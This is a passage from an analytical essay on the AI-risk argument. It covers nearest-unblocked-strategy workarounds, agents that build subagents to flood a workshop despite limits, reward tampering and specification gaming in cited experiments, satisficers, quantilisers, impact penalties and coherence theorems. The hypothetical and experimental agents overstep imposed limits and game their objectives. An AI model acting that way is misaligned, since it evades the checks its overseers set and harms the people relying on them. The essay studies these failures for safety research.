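Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* names this pattern. If an agent's makers penalise the option it ranks highest, the agent will often choose the most similar option that escapes the penalty, because whatever made the first option score well usually makes similar ones score well too.

The article describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Once it is clever enough to think of giving people heroin, the programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which it does so. It turns to cocaine, and then to inventing an unlisted drug. They penalise all forcible drugging by the AI, so it plans to build a separate machine to do the drugging, then considers paying humans to do it, and then running an advertising campaign. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping with the garbage. Later,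 when nobody can edit its goal any longer, it notices that it could make people's brains produce their own opiates. The programmers catch every plan but the last before the AI can carry it out, which is a generous assumption.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a limit on quantity in his cauldron example. The owner of a workshop tells an agent to fill a cauldron, but the agent's objective rewards every extra bucket, so it floods the workshop. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. Four ten-litre buckets of water weigh about 40 kilograms, so the limit leaves room for what the owner wanted. The agent instead uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which build still more agents, and together they flood the workshop again.

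According to the article, the problem arises when three conditions hold: the agent searches for whatever satisfies some criterion, such as good consequences for its goal; the setting is too complicated for anyone to describe all the relevant alternatives; and the agent's makers lack a complete statement of what they value in that setting. A ban on the centre square works perfectly in noughts and crosses because there are only eight other squares to check. The conditions also explain why prohibitions work so well in ordinary engineering. A lift controller that must not move the lift with its doors open won't find a way round the rule, because it doesn't search for anything.

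A commenter on the article, whom another participant addresses as Paul, accepts the reasoning but doubts that it matters much. He thinks a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties looks "totally doomed", so sensible developers will build something else. The reply is that any advanced agent will probably maximise something over a wide range of options, whatever its makers call the design. This dispute is about premise 6 (maximiser). The argument seems to me hard to resist when applied to a maximiser with a list of banned strategies, if "reliably" means for every strategy the machine might later discover.

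 It has much less force against a system that does not search for ways round its rules.

### A cauldron that is full enough

The owner could set a goal that the agent can fully achieve. Suppose the objective gives 1 point if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 points otherwise. If the agent pours in four buckets and stops, it has perhaps a 99.9 per cent chance of success, since the cauldron might leak or somebody might tip it over. In Arbital's version, the agent finds it can raise the chance to 99.99 per cent by building subagents that keep refilling the cauldron, which raises its expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999. A maximiser chooses the higher expected score however small the gain, so it builds the subagents.

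The AI whose goal is exactly 15 widgets has the same incentive, because control over its surroundings makes it more certain of getting 15 and no more. An AI that has to make ten paperclips also has this incentive if it is rewarded for being certain that it has made them. Arbital's *Mild optimization* states the general condition, using the example of painting one car pink. If using a little more energy would slightly improve any plan, an agent that maximises only its chance of success will use all the energy it can get.

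Much depends on the words "cares only". If the agent loses 0.001 points for each subagent it builds, building even one to gain 0.0009 points lowers its score, so a maximiser will pour four buckets and stop. A penalty for effort therefore helps, but it must cover the effects that people would mind. If it covers only the energy the agent itself uses, the agent can build one small subagent and leave the rest of the work to it.

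Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three artificial needs, for new views, picking things up and opening doors, and earned a reward for relieving them. This extra reward was capped at 0.75 points per episode. Metoyer gave some agents a button that reset their needs to zero. Without the button, agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, but with it they learned it in only 2 of 80.

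Maximising the objective would not have produced this failure. In each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some way of completing the task earned more than the cap, and the best plans found pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal. The agents never learned such plans, and their behaviour stayed close to random. Because they fell far short of the maximum, their failure is not evidence for the maximiser argument, in which an agent like the cauldron one fails by maximising too well. It does show that a cap on what an agent can gain from tampering may fail to protect the task. A penalty of 0.1 points per press restored task completion in every run, so a simple penalty worked in a world with one known button.

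### Satisficers

A satisficer does not try to improve a chance of success that is already high enough. If its threshold is an expected score of 0.999, using four buckets is acceptable, but so is flooding the workshop, since that also scores above 0.999. The definition does not determine which acceptable option the agent takes.

If the council's machine picked at random among the three strategies that score above 50, it would do harm two times in three. If it took the first acceptable strategy it found, the result would depend on the order of the search. Arbital points out that one optimising step anywhere in the process can bring back the extreme strategies. For example, the part of the program that proposes plans might favour the one that takes up the least disk space, which might be the flood.

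Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer might also turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser does at least as well by its own objective as a satisficer with the same objective and abilities, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan that would meet its threshold, it could instead meet the threshold by becoming a maximiser, which would then do the planning. This may be easier for a program that can rewrite itself. A satisficer that cannot rewrite itself could build a separate maximiser.

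Commenters objected that a satisficer whose current plan is good enough has no reason to change. A commenter, BruceyB, answered with a case in which it does. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9 but can refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so she has to become a maximiser to meet her threshold.

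The example works because 9 is the most that anyone can expect from the game. With a threshold of 8.5, Sally could remain a satisficer. She could also keep the threshold of 9 and commit before the toss to refusing the first prize, without becoming a maximiser in her other choices. Armstrong's title is therefore too strong, since most satisficers would be indifferent to becoming maximisers rather than want to. Indifference is still a weakness. Arbital describes satisficing as consistent but not stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but may approve equally of a maximiser's. How often a satisficer would build a maximiser depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition does not specify.

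### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that does specify this. Her 2016 paper, *Quantilizers*, announced and summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a base distribution. This lists possible actions and the probability of each under ordinary behaviour, for example how likely a person would be to take it. A *q*-quantiliser ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability, and picks at random from that part. A 0.01-quantiliser picks from the top 1 per cent of ordinary behaviour. If *q* is 1, it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as *q* approaches 0, it increasingly resembles a maximiser restricted to things people might do.

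The safety guarantee follows from how the probabilities change. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under ordinary behaviour. The quantiliser keeps actions with a total probability of *q* and scales them up so that they add to 1, which multiplies each by 1/*q*. Every other action drops to zero. (An action on the boundary may be kept only in part.) So for every action,

quantiliser's probability of *a* ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*

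Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour

Suppose a disaster counts as a harm of 1 and anything else as 0, so that expected harm is the probability of disaster. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster one time in a million, a 0.01-quantiliser does so at most 100 times as often, or one time in ten thousand. A maximiser might do so every time. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous, whereas a list of prohibitions gives no such protection. Taylor also shows that no other rule gets a higher expected score while giving the same guarantee.

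The language model with three possible answers, from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes a good test, because its worst answer is rare but has the highest score. A quantiliser would give the following results:

| *q* | Chance of first answer | Chance of second | Chance of third | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
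| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

When *q* is 0.5, the quantiliser drops the mediocre second answer and only doubles the chance of the bad one. When *q* is 0.02, it always gives the bad answer, just as a maximiser would. The guarantee no longer limits the risk once *q* is as small as the chance of the bad action under ordinary behaviour, so whoever sets *q* needs some idea of how often ordinary behaviour goes wrong.

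Quantilisers are also less likely to build a maximiser and hand control to it. If people in the same position would build one only one time in a million, a 0.01-quantiliser will do so at most one time in ten thousand. This protection depends on whose behaviour the base distribution describes, and it would be weak if that were the staff of an AI company, who would be more likely to build a maximiser.

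### What quantilisers give up

The limit on unusual harm also limits unusual success. If a person would find a cure for some disease one time in a billion, a 0.01-quantiliser will find it at most one time in ten million. Makers who want better than the top 1 per cent of human performance must lower *q*, which weakens the bound on harm in proportion.

Repeated decisions weaken this bound much faster. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps, and a person would take each one independently one time in a hundred. Ordinary behaviour then leads to disaster one time in a million. A 0.01-quantiliser that chooses all three steps as a single plan raises this to at most one in ten thousand. But if it makes three separate choices, and the harmful step makes up the top 1 per cent each time, it takes all three steps with certainty. For *n* separate decisions, the factor can be as large as (1/*q*)^*n*.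 If each decision does separate damage, total expected harm still rises by a factor of no more than 100, so the danger comes from decisions that cause disaster only in combination. Choosing one plan for a whole year would restore the bound, but the machine would then perform only as well as the top 1 per cent of year-long human plans.

The guarantee is also of little use when ordinary actions carry large risks that large benefits offset, because a quantiliser can multiply the risks by 100 without preserving the benefits. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilising gives the best guarantee when the stated score may greatly overstate an action's true value but can understate it only to a limited degree. If the score may understate the value without limit but can overstate it only to a limited degree, either imitating or maximising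 offers a better guarantee. If the score can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. A car had to cross a hill but was scored on how far to the right it was, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The agents trained to maximise exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better. A 0.01-quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball, even though pinball was the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee. The programs had to learn from a limited number of human attempts, and the theorem does not cover the errors they made in learning.

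Errors of this kind could matter greatly in situations that the examples do not cover. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a penalty for departing from a base model that imitates people, a close relative of quantilisation that developers use on language models. They prove that if the base model is an ideal statistical imitator, an agent in a new kind of situation can come close to the highest possible score while incurring only a small penalty, even if the people the base model imitates would never act that way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* relies on a similar penalty for its theorem that limited capability can make a flawed objective helpful.

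The imitator has not seen people in that situation, so it has to give some probability to many things they would never do. It should leave more probability for simple patterns of behaviour, such as pursuing a high score. More training data reduces this problem very slowly, because simple events without precedent keep occurring. For a quantiliser, the errors would raise the expected harm under its base distribution. If the learned model gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a thousand when the true figure is one in a million, a 0.01-quantiliser may take it one time in ten.

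Cohen and colleagues trained a language model under such a penalty and found the kind of behaviour they had predicted, which they describe as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but they don't yet have a practical way to build one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a more encouraging result. It describes an agent that visits every state, then picks one at random from those with high observed rewards and stays there. If only a small fraction of states give false rewards, the agent loses little on average.

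LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. It is still the best of these repairs as a reply to premise 5, because it comes with a proof that an agent can use a flawed objective, do better than the people it imitates and keep the danger within a known limit. The proof does not show that such an agent could do what people want a superintelligence to do. Later *aspiration-based* designs aim for a target without maximising anything, and *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* calls for far more research on them.

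### Penalising side effects

Another repair is to subtract points for every change the agent makes to the world beyond its task. This *impact penalty* would count against flooding the workshop however the agent did it, so nobody would have to foresee the use of subagents. *LCO* (2026), a method for language-model agents, combines a proxy score with a penalty for side effects at each step. It is hard to decide what counts as an effect. Filling a cauldron changes the position of countless water molecules, which nobody minds, while a cure for cancer would change the whole of society, which people want. Arbital says that no known formula captures the intuitive meaning of impact, and that some perverse solutions have little impact anyway. The penalty is also a proxy, so a maximiser would search for strange ways to make it as small as possible. Arbital therefore suggests combining a small goal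 and an impact penalty with some form of mild optimisation, so that the agent searches less hard for solutions that exploit flaws in the penalty.

### Whether an AI could be lazy

People unfamiliar with quantilisers often suggest that an AI might not try very hard. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this idea in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They grant that lazy people are in one sense very safe to be around, since becoming a tyrant takes effort, but they think a lazy and very capable AI would be neither easy to make nor safe.

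*Can we just make it lazy?* argues that a lazy AI might well build a more energetic one, just as a lazy person might well create a hard-working servant if doing so were easy. This is Armstrong's argument, and it has the same limits. It shows that laziness does not rule out building a maximiser, but a lazy agent might also avoid building one because controlling it would take effort.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues separately that an AI with many goals will never be satisfied if even one of them always leaves room for more. A diver whose equipment fails will fight for oxygen, but someone with enough oxygen doesn't stockpile it. The desire for wealth or for a better world is harder to satisfy, so a person with both kinds of desire is never satisfied overall. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep checking the paint and building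 defences against anyone who might paint it blue.

The logic is sound for a maximiser that adds up its goals, but an agent can be unsatisfied without taking everything. A farmer may always want more land and still not steal her neighbour's, because she also cares about the neighbour or about not being a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would need a reason to leave people their resources, and they expect it to have no reason that would turn out well for people. This expectation is about which goals an AI will have, and it does not follow from the insatiability of some desires.

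Other parts of their case are predictions, which they often label as such. They guess that companies would not train AIs to avoid excessive effort, because hard-working agents are more profitable. They predict that a large international project that tried anyway would produce "something like a surface patch" that failed as the AI grew capable enough to cure cancer. They also predict that a superintelligence would not stay lazy, mainly because they conclude from past research that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little and making sure nothing else pushes harder. The failures of satisficers give this some support. Quantilisers are some evidence against it, since their rule is short and discourages them from building maximisers.

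One reply to the maximiser argument is that people and firms often stop once they have enough. Research on job seekers reported by the British Psychological Society distinguishes maximisers, who pursue the best possible job, from satisficers, who accept one that is good enough, and suggests that maximisers may end up less happy with the jobs they get. Many family businesses stay small although their owners could expand them. These intelligent agents have many goals, some of them insatiable, but they do not usually build something to pursue those goals without limit.

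Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people stop partly because going on is hard. They ask people who claim to have no large ambitions whether they would turn down a friendly genie's offer to wipe out malaria. Few people would, and a more capable agent can do more with the same effort. This is a fair reason not to infer too much from the habits of people with limited powers. But someone who accepts the genie's offer has not agreed to turn the planet into hospitals. The example shows that people would do more if it were easy, but it does not show that they would never stop. Yudkowsky and Soares also offer no experiment in which trained moderation disappears as an AI becomes more capable, so that part of their case remains a forecast.

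## Whether high capability makes an agent a maximiser

A quantiliser does not always take the option with the highest expected score, so an agent need not be a maximiser. Premise 6 (maximiser) is that a sufficiently capable AI will nevertheless act as a maximiser of some fixed objective. Its defenders give a mathematical argument, which starts from the losses that inconsistent agents suffer, and a practical argument about what it takes to finish long, difficult tasks.

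### Paying to go round in circles

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses pizza to illustrate the losses. Suppose an agent prefers onion to pineapple, mushroom to onion and pineapple to mushroom, and will pay a penny to exchange its slice for one it prefers. It starts with a slice of pineapple pizza and a dollar.

| Exchange | Slice the agent holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Pineapple | $1.00 |
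| Pineapple for onion | Onion | $0.99 |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | $0.98 |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | $0.97 |

The agent has its old slice back and is three pennies poorer. After 33 rounds it has one penny left. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. (In Arbital's version the agent pays for only one exchange per round, so it loses money more slowly.) A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Keeping the pineapple slice and the dollar dominates trading.

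Circular preferences break one of the four axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The axioms concern choices between lotteries, or gambles over outcomes.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
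- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still does so if there is some fixed chance that it will get a third lottery, Z, whichever it picks.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called a *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Suppose another agent, whose preferences are not circular, likes onion best and pineapple least, and we give onion a utility of 1 and pineapple a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed slice of mushroom and a 70 per cent chance of onion (with pineapple otherwise), mushroom has a utility of 0.7. These three utilities determine the agent's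 preferences among all gambles on these toppings. For example, a 60 per cent chance of mushroom (with pineapple otherwise) has an average utility of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the agent must prefer a 45 per cent chance of onion (with pineapple otherwise), which has an average utility of 0.45.

An agent like this fits the definition of a maximiser, with its utilities as the fixed objective. It does not have to calculate utilities, as long as it chooses as if it did.

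### From sure losses to goals

The argument for premise 6 then has three steps. First, a sufficiently capable agent will not follow dominated strategies. Second, an agent that avoids dominated strategies must choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Third, an agent that maximises expected utility pursues a goal in the world, so it has the usual instrumental reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from changing its goal.

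The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), traces the middle step to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities, without assuming any axioms. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro added that a system with a utility function will try to protect it from modification. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), argued from a family of theorems that an agent whose behaviour does not fit expected utility must be defeating its own purposes somewhere. Adam Bales notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than the three-step argument.

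The claim that capable agents avoid dominated strategies is the most secure of the three. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) argues that if people could see a superintelligent agent wasting money, the agent presumably could too. He adds that an agent might leave a flaw alone if it was not worth fixing. The pizza eater, for example, loses money only if somebody offers it the right exchanges in the right order.

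### An egg, an album and a dollar

Thornley disputes the step from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility. He argues that none of the theorems usually cited for it implies that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not refer to losses. "Dutch book" arguments, which show how a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone with inconsistent beliefs, put no limits on what that person wants. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

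Money pumps might link capability to the four axioms. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers one for each axiom. A pump counts against an agent's preferences only if it works even when the agent knows which offers are coming, since otherwise the loss might be due to ignorance. But Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, as Thornley points out, so the whole case depends on that axiom.

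Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even though it has to choose one of the options it faces, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once a dollar is added to it. Someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and no assignment of utilities can describe it. If the egg and the album had equal utilities, the agent would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. If they had unequal utilities, the agent would have preferred one of them before the dollar was added.

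A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent owns the egg and a dollar. The trader offers the album for both, then offers the egg alone for the album. The agent has no preference against either deal, so it might accept both and be left with only the egg.

However, the agent's preferences don't require it to accept, and it can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent took the album, it turned down the egg with the dollar. The egg alone is worse than the egg with the dollar, so the agent keeps the album, which it does not consider worse than what it had at the start.

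Thornley also proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent gives up A to reach a choice between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. Taking C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

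In the comments on the essay, Shah objected that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd, and offered a small theorem of his own. If an agent can put a price on every possible exchange, and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted this but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah acknowledged that an agent that can price every exchange also has no gaps in its preferences to begin with. They agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left an assumption unstated.

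Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has traded the egg and the dollar for the album will refuse the egg from then on, as if it preferred the album. The longer it trades, the more its choices may resemble those of an agent with complete preferences, which it has settled arbitrarily along the way. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also be dangerous, since one that cannot rank eggs against albums may still prefer more paperclips to fewer, and take over the world to get them. Thornley has shown that an agent can avoid sure losses without being a maximiser, which refutes the proof but does not show that such an agent is safe.

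Bales also concludes that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. Even cruder methods than Thornley's rule would work. The pizza eater could keep its circular preferences and refuse to trade with strangers, or look ahead and see where the three exchanges lead. Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI instead of one. He thinks it is sometimes more important to work out what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop than to describe its decision procedure formally.

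### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah's objection is to the step from maximising expected utility to pursuing a goal. Any behaviour at all, he argues, maximises some utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the robot's next action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

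The robot scores 1 at every moment, and any other behaviour would score less, so it is a perfect maximiser of *U*. But nobody could have used this fact to predict that it would twitch, because the same construction works for a robot that sits still or plays the violin. The robot also has none of the dangerous instrumental aims, whereas one that wanted to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply. Shah's other examples are an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with A, and one that follows a long list of randomly generated actions.

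The construction works because it attaches utilities to whole histories. The pizza eater has lost three pennies and gained nothing if only the present state of the world matters, but if histories matter, it may have wanted to hold each kind of slice in turn. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not used her as a money pump, because she wanted the trip. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI would care only about states of the world, and utilities that depend only on states cannot capture everything people care about.

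Shah agrees that nobody would bother to build a superintelligent twitching robot, but points out that this is a fact about what people build, which no theorem about consistency can establish. He also concedes that an AI that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function will usually pursue a goal, because a function that can be explicitly represented in a program has to be fairly simple.

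Since histories include the agent's own actions, a perfectly consistent agent can have an action-based objective, which scores the act itself. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) compares a financial agent that cares only about profit with agents that also care about how they act, and argues that in theory agents of the second kind can be just as competitive. For example, a trading program's objective might be its profits minus a million dollars for every lie it tells. No money pump would give it a reason to drop the penalty. It might still look for ways to mislead people without quite lying, so the difficulties described under premise 5 (patches) would also apply to it.

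### Which utility functions are likely

If contrived functions like *U* are rare in practice, knowing that an agent maximises something might still be informative. A 2019 reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, develops this idea in terms of prediction. A program can predict the twitching robot just by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that simulated the world and worked out which action maximised *U* would be longer and no more accurate. A chess program, however, is much easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. According to the *Comment*, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser, and most systems more intelligent than people will probably be goal-directed in this sense.

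Shah answered that this proves too much, because many of his relatives can best predict what a laptop will do by imagining that it is pursuing some goal, yet they need not worry that it will take over the world. His answer works well against a definition that depends on what a particular observer finds convenient, but less well against one based on the shortest program that makes the predictions.

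Simplicity does exclude some strange behaviour. An agent that receives one of ten signals at each of 100 moments could face 10^100 different sequences of signals, and no physical machine could store a separate, arbitrary response to each. But "twitch" and "choose the option that starts with A" are very short rules, so simplicity favours goals over enormous lists of actions but not over simple habits. A better reason to expect goals again depends on what people want from AI. They want it to do work, and such habits are useless for that.

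Shah shows that consistency does not rule out any behaviour, but Grace points out that it could still make some behaviours more likely than others. She also argues that an agent can look consistent from outside without being so. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably move once the couple in it resolve their disagreement.

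She gives a more realistic case, in which an assistant program buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and cannot use the extra classes. An observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence of choices ideal. But if the program actually prefers good memberships and saving money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a more consistent rival would have an advantage over it.

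Grace thinks such changes usually produce a more consistent version of the same agent. An agent that was indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen will probably come to value a red ball at about twelve blue ones, rather than acquire an unrelated goal. It will also waste less effort working against itself, so it will pursue its aims more forcefully. She does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

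Answers to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais are a well-known example. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Together these preferences violate independence, because the second pair of options differs from the first only in that both options pay nothing, instead of a million, in the same 89 per cent of cases. People with these preferences can still run companies and design aircraft.

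Grace's argument gives premise 6 some support if the AI already has something like preferences, but it does not suggest that the AI will end up wanting only one thing. On her own account, a mixture of aims and scruples would become more consistent but remain a mixture. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* doubts that the result would even be a single utility function. An agent that likes dogs and diamonds may learn to make sensible plans that waste neither, without applying one fixed scale of value in every situation. This objection is only as strong as the theory it is based on, which is that learned values are influences that particular contexts activate.

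### What long tasks select for

One of MIRI's main claims is that a superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour. This claim does not have to depend on the theorems. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) summarises Carlsmith's argument that systems which pursue goals competently are well placed to carry out complex tasks, so developers may build them on purpose. Even if developers don't, training a system to do complex tasks well may produce one that pursues goals.

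To illustrate how this could happen, suppose each step of a task has a 5 per cent chance of meeting an obstacle, such as a missing file or a late delivery. One system follows a fixed recipe and fails at the first obstacle. Another tracks the result it is supposed to produce and gets round nine obstacles in ten.

| Steps in the task | Fixed recipe succeeds | Persistent system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
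| 1 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% |

The two systems are hard to tell apart on a single step, but on a task of a hundred steps the persistent one succeeds about a hundred times as often. A training process that rewards success on long tasks will therefore strongly favour persistence, even if nobody has thought about utility functions.

In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky discussed how far this reasoning extends. Ngo thought it plausible that developers could build AIs that understood the world much better than people but were much less inclined to act on it. For example, an AI trained to prove theorems might become far better at it than any human without acquiring goals about the real world. He thought people want power largely because they evolved in conditions where seeking it gave them an advantage, whereas AIs trained to answer questions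 would develop under different conditions.

Yudkowsky replied that many difficult problems have the same underlying form, a search for an action whose result will score highly. Humans prove theorems with abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans, so he expected whatever made an AI good at mathematics to carry over to other tasks. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars very well, which would also make it able to drive blue ones because the two tasks have so much in common.

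The comparison is good evidence about ability but weaker evidence about motive. A system that can drive blue cars may not want to, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that someone might try to build a system that could drive both red and blue cars but refused to drive blue ones. Similarly, a brilliant scientific AI would probably understand how to gain power, but that doesn't show that it would try to.

The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that a "shallow" mind with a huge memory for patterns of proof might, with enough searching, prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach without becoming dangerous. He also agreed, in a broad sense, that it would be easier to build an AI with Einstein's ability at science than one with equal ability at taking over the world, because human brains have evolved very little for science. But he thought that anyone who did not know what the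 two abilities had in common would overestimate how good an AI could get at science without also getting good at taking over the world. He admitted that he had not had much luck explaining what they had in common, so the central claim of his case is hard to assess.

The argument from long tasks is better evidence for premise 6 than the coherence theorems are, but it supports a narrower claim. The persistent system in the table steers towards the result of its current task, whereas the maximiser in Bostrom's story has one objective that never changes and is never finished. The persistent system might have a different task tomorrow, and it might follow strict rules about how to carry out either task. A builder, for example, can finish a bridge despite floods and strikes without going on to build as many bridges as possible.

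Persistence could be dangerous even in an agent that is not a maximiser. Training that rewards a system for getting round obstacles such as late deliveries may also teach it to get round safety checks, because a safety check that blocks a task is an obstacle too.

### Bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, rejects the assumption that very capable AI must be an agent with goals of its own. According to Bales and colleagues, he argues that building advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is possible and desirable. He proposes a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. One service might translate a contract, another design a circuit and a third test the design. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, but no single system would have to pursue one objective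 across every field.

The council could handle its litter problem this way, using one service to predict where litter will collect and another to plan routes for the street sweepers, while council staff decide which plan to use. The routing service might be superhuman at planning routes, but it would not have the option of disconnecting the complaints line.

If Drexler's proposal works, a world of highly capable AI need not contain a maximiser. The proposal is weaker as a forecast, because people may still choose to build agents. A year-long project needs somebody to notice that the circuit no longer fits the contract and to change the plan. If people do this, the work moves at human speed. If an AI does it, that AI has the kind of long task that favours persistence. Bales and colleagues mention Auto-GPT, which added internet access and other abilities to ChatGPT so that it could act as an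 assistant, as an early attempt to give a language model the structure that goals require. Its creators could have left the model as a service that answered questions, but found an agent more useful.

### One goal and a flexible mind

Francis Heylighen goes further than Drexler in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) and argues that a capable single-minded maximiser is impossible. He thinks no agent can have a rigid goal that determines all its decisions and still be flexible enough to cope with a complex world.

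His reason is that no computer could compare all the possibilities. A chess player has about 30 moves to choose from at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2,000 forms. Outside a game, there is no limit to what might happen next. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore almost everything and attend to what is relevant. Philosophers and AI researchers call the difficulty of doing this the *frame problem*.

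Heylighen believes that living things rely on many separate values, each of which evolved to respond to a different kind of situation. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before it has worked out any consequences. These values often conflict, which he regards as an advantage, because each stops the others from going to extremes, and a value that loses in one situation can take over when circumstances change. An animal that is approaching something flees when it hears a twig crack. A paperclip maximiser would have no such guides. If it set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, sunspots, nesting birds and irregular supplies, and then how its remedies interfered with each other, since replacing wood with metal, for instance, stops the termites but creates a risk of rust.

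Chess, however, is a poor example for his purpose. The program Stockfish has winning as its only objective, and it plays better than any human. It uses rules of thumb to decide which lines to follow instead of examining 10^88 games. Yudkowsky's bounded maximiser could work the same way. Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb solve the problem in particular fields, but doubts that they generalise well from one field to another.

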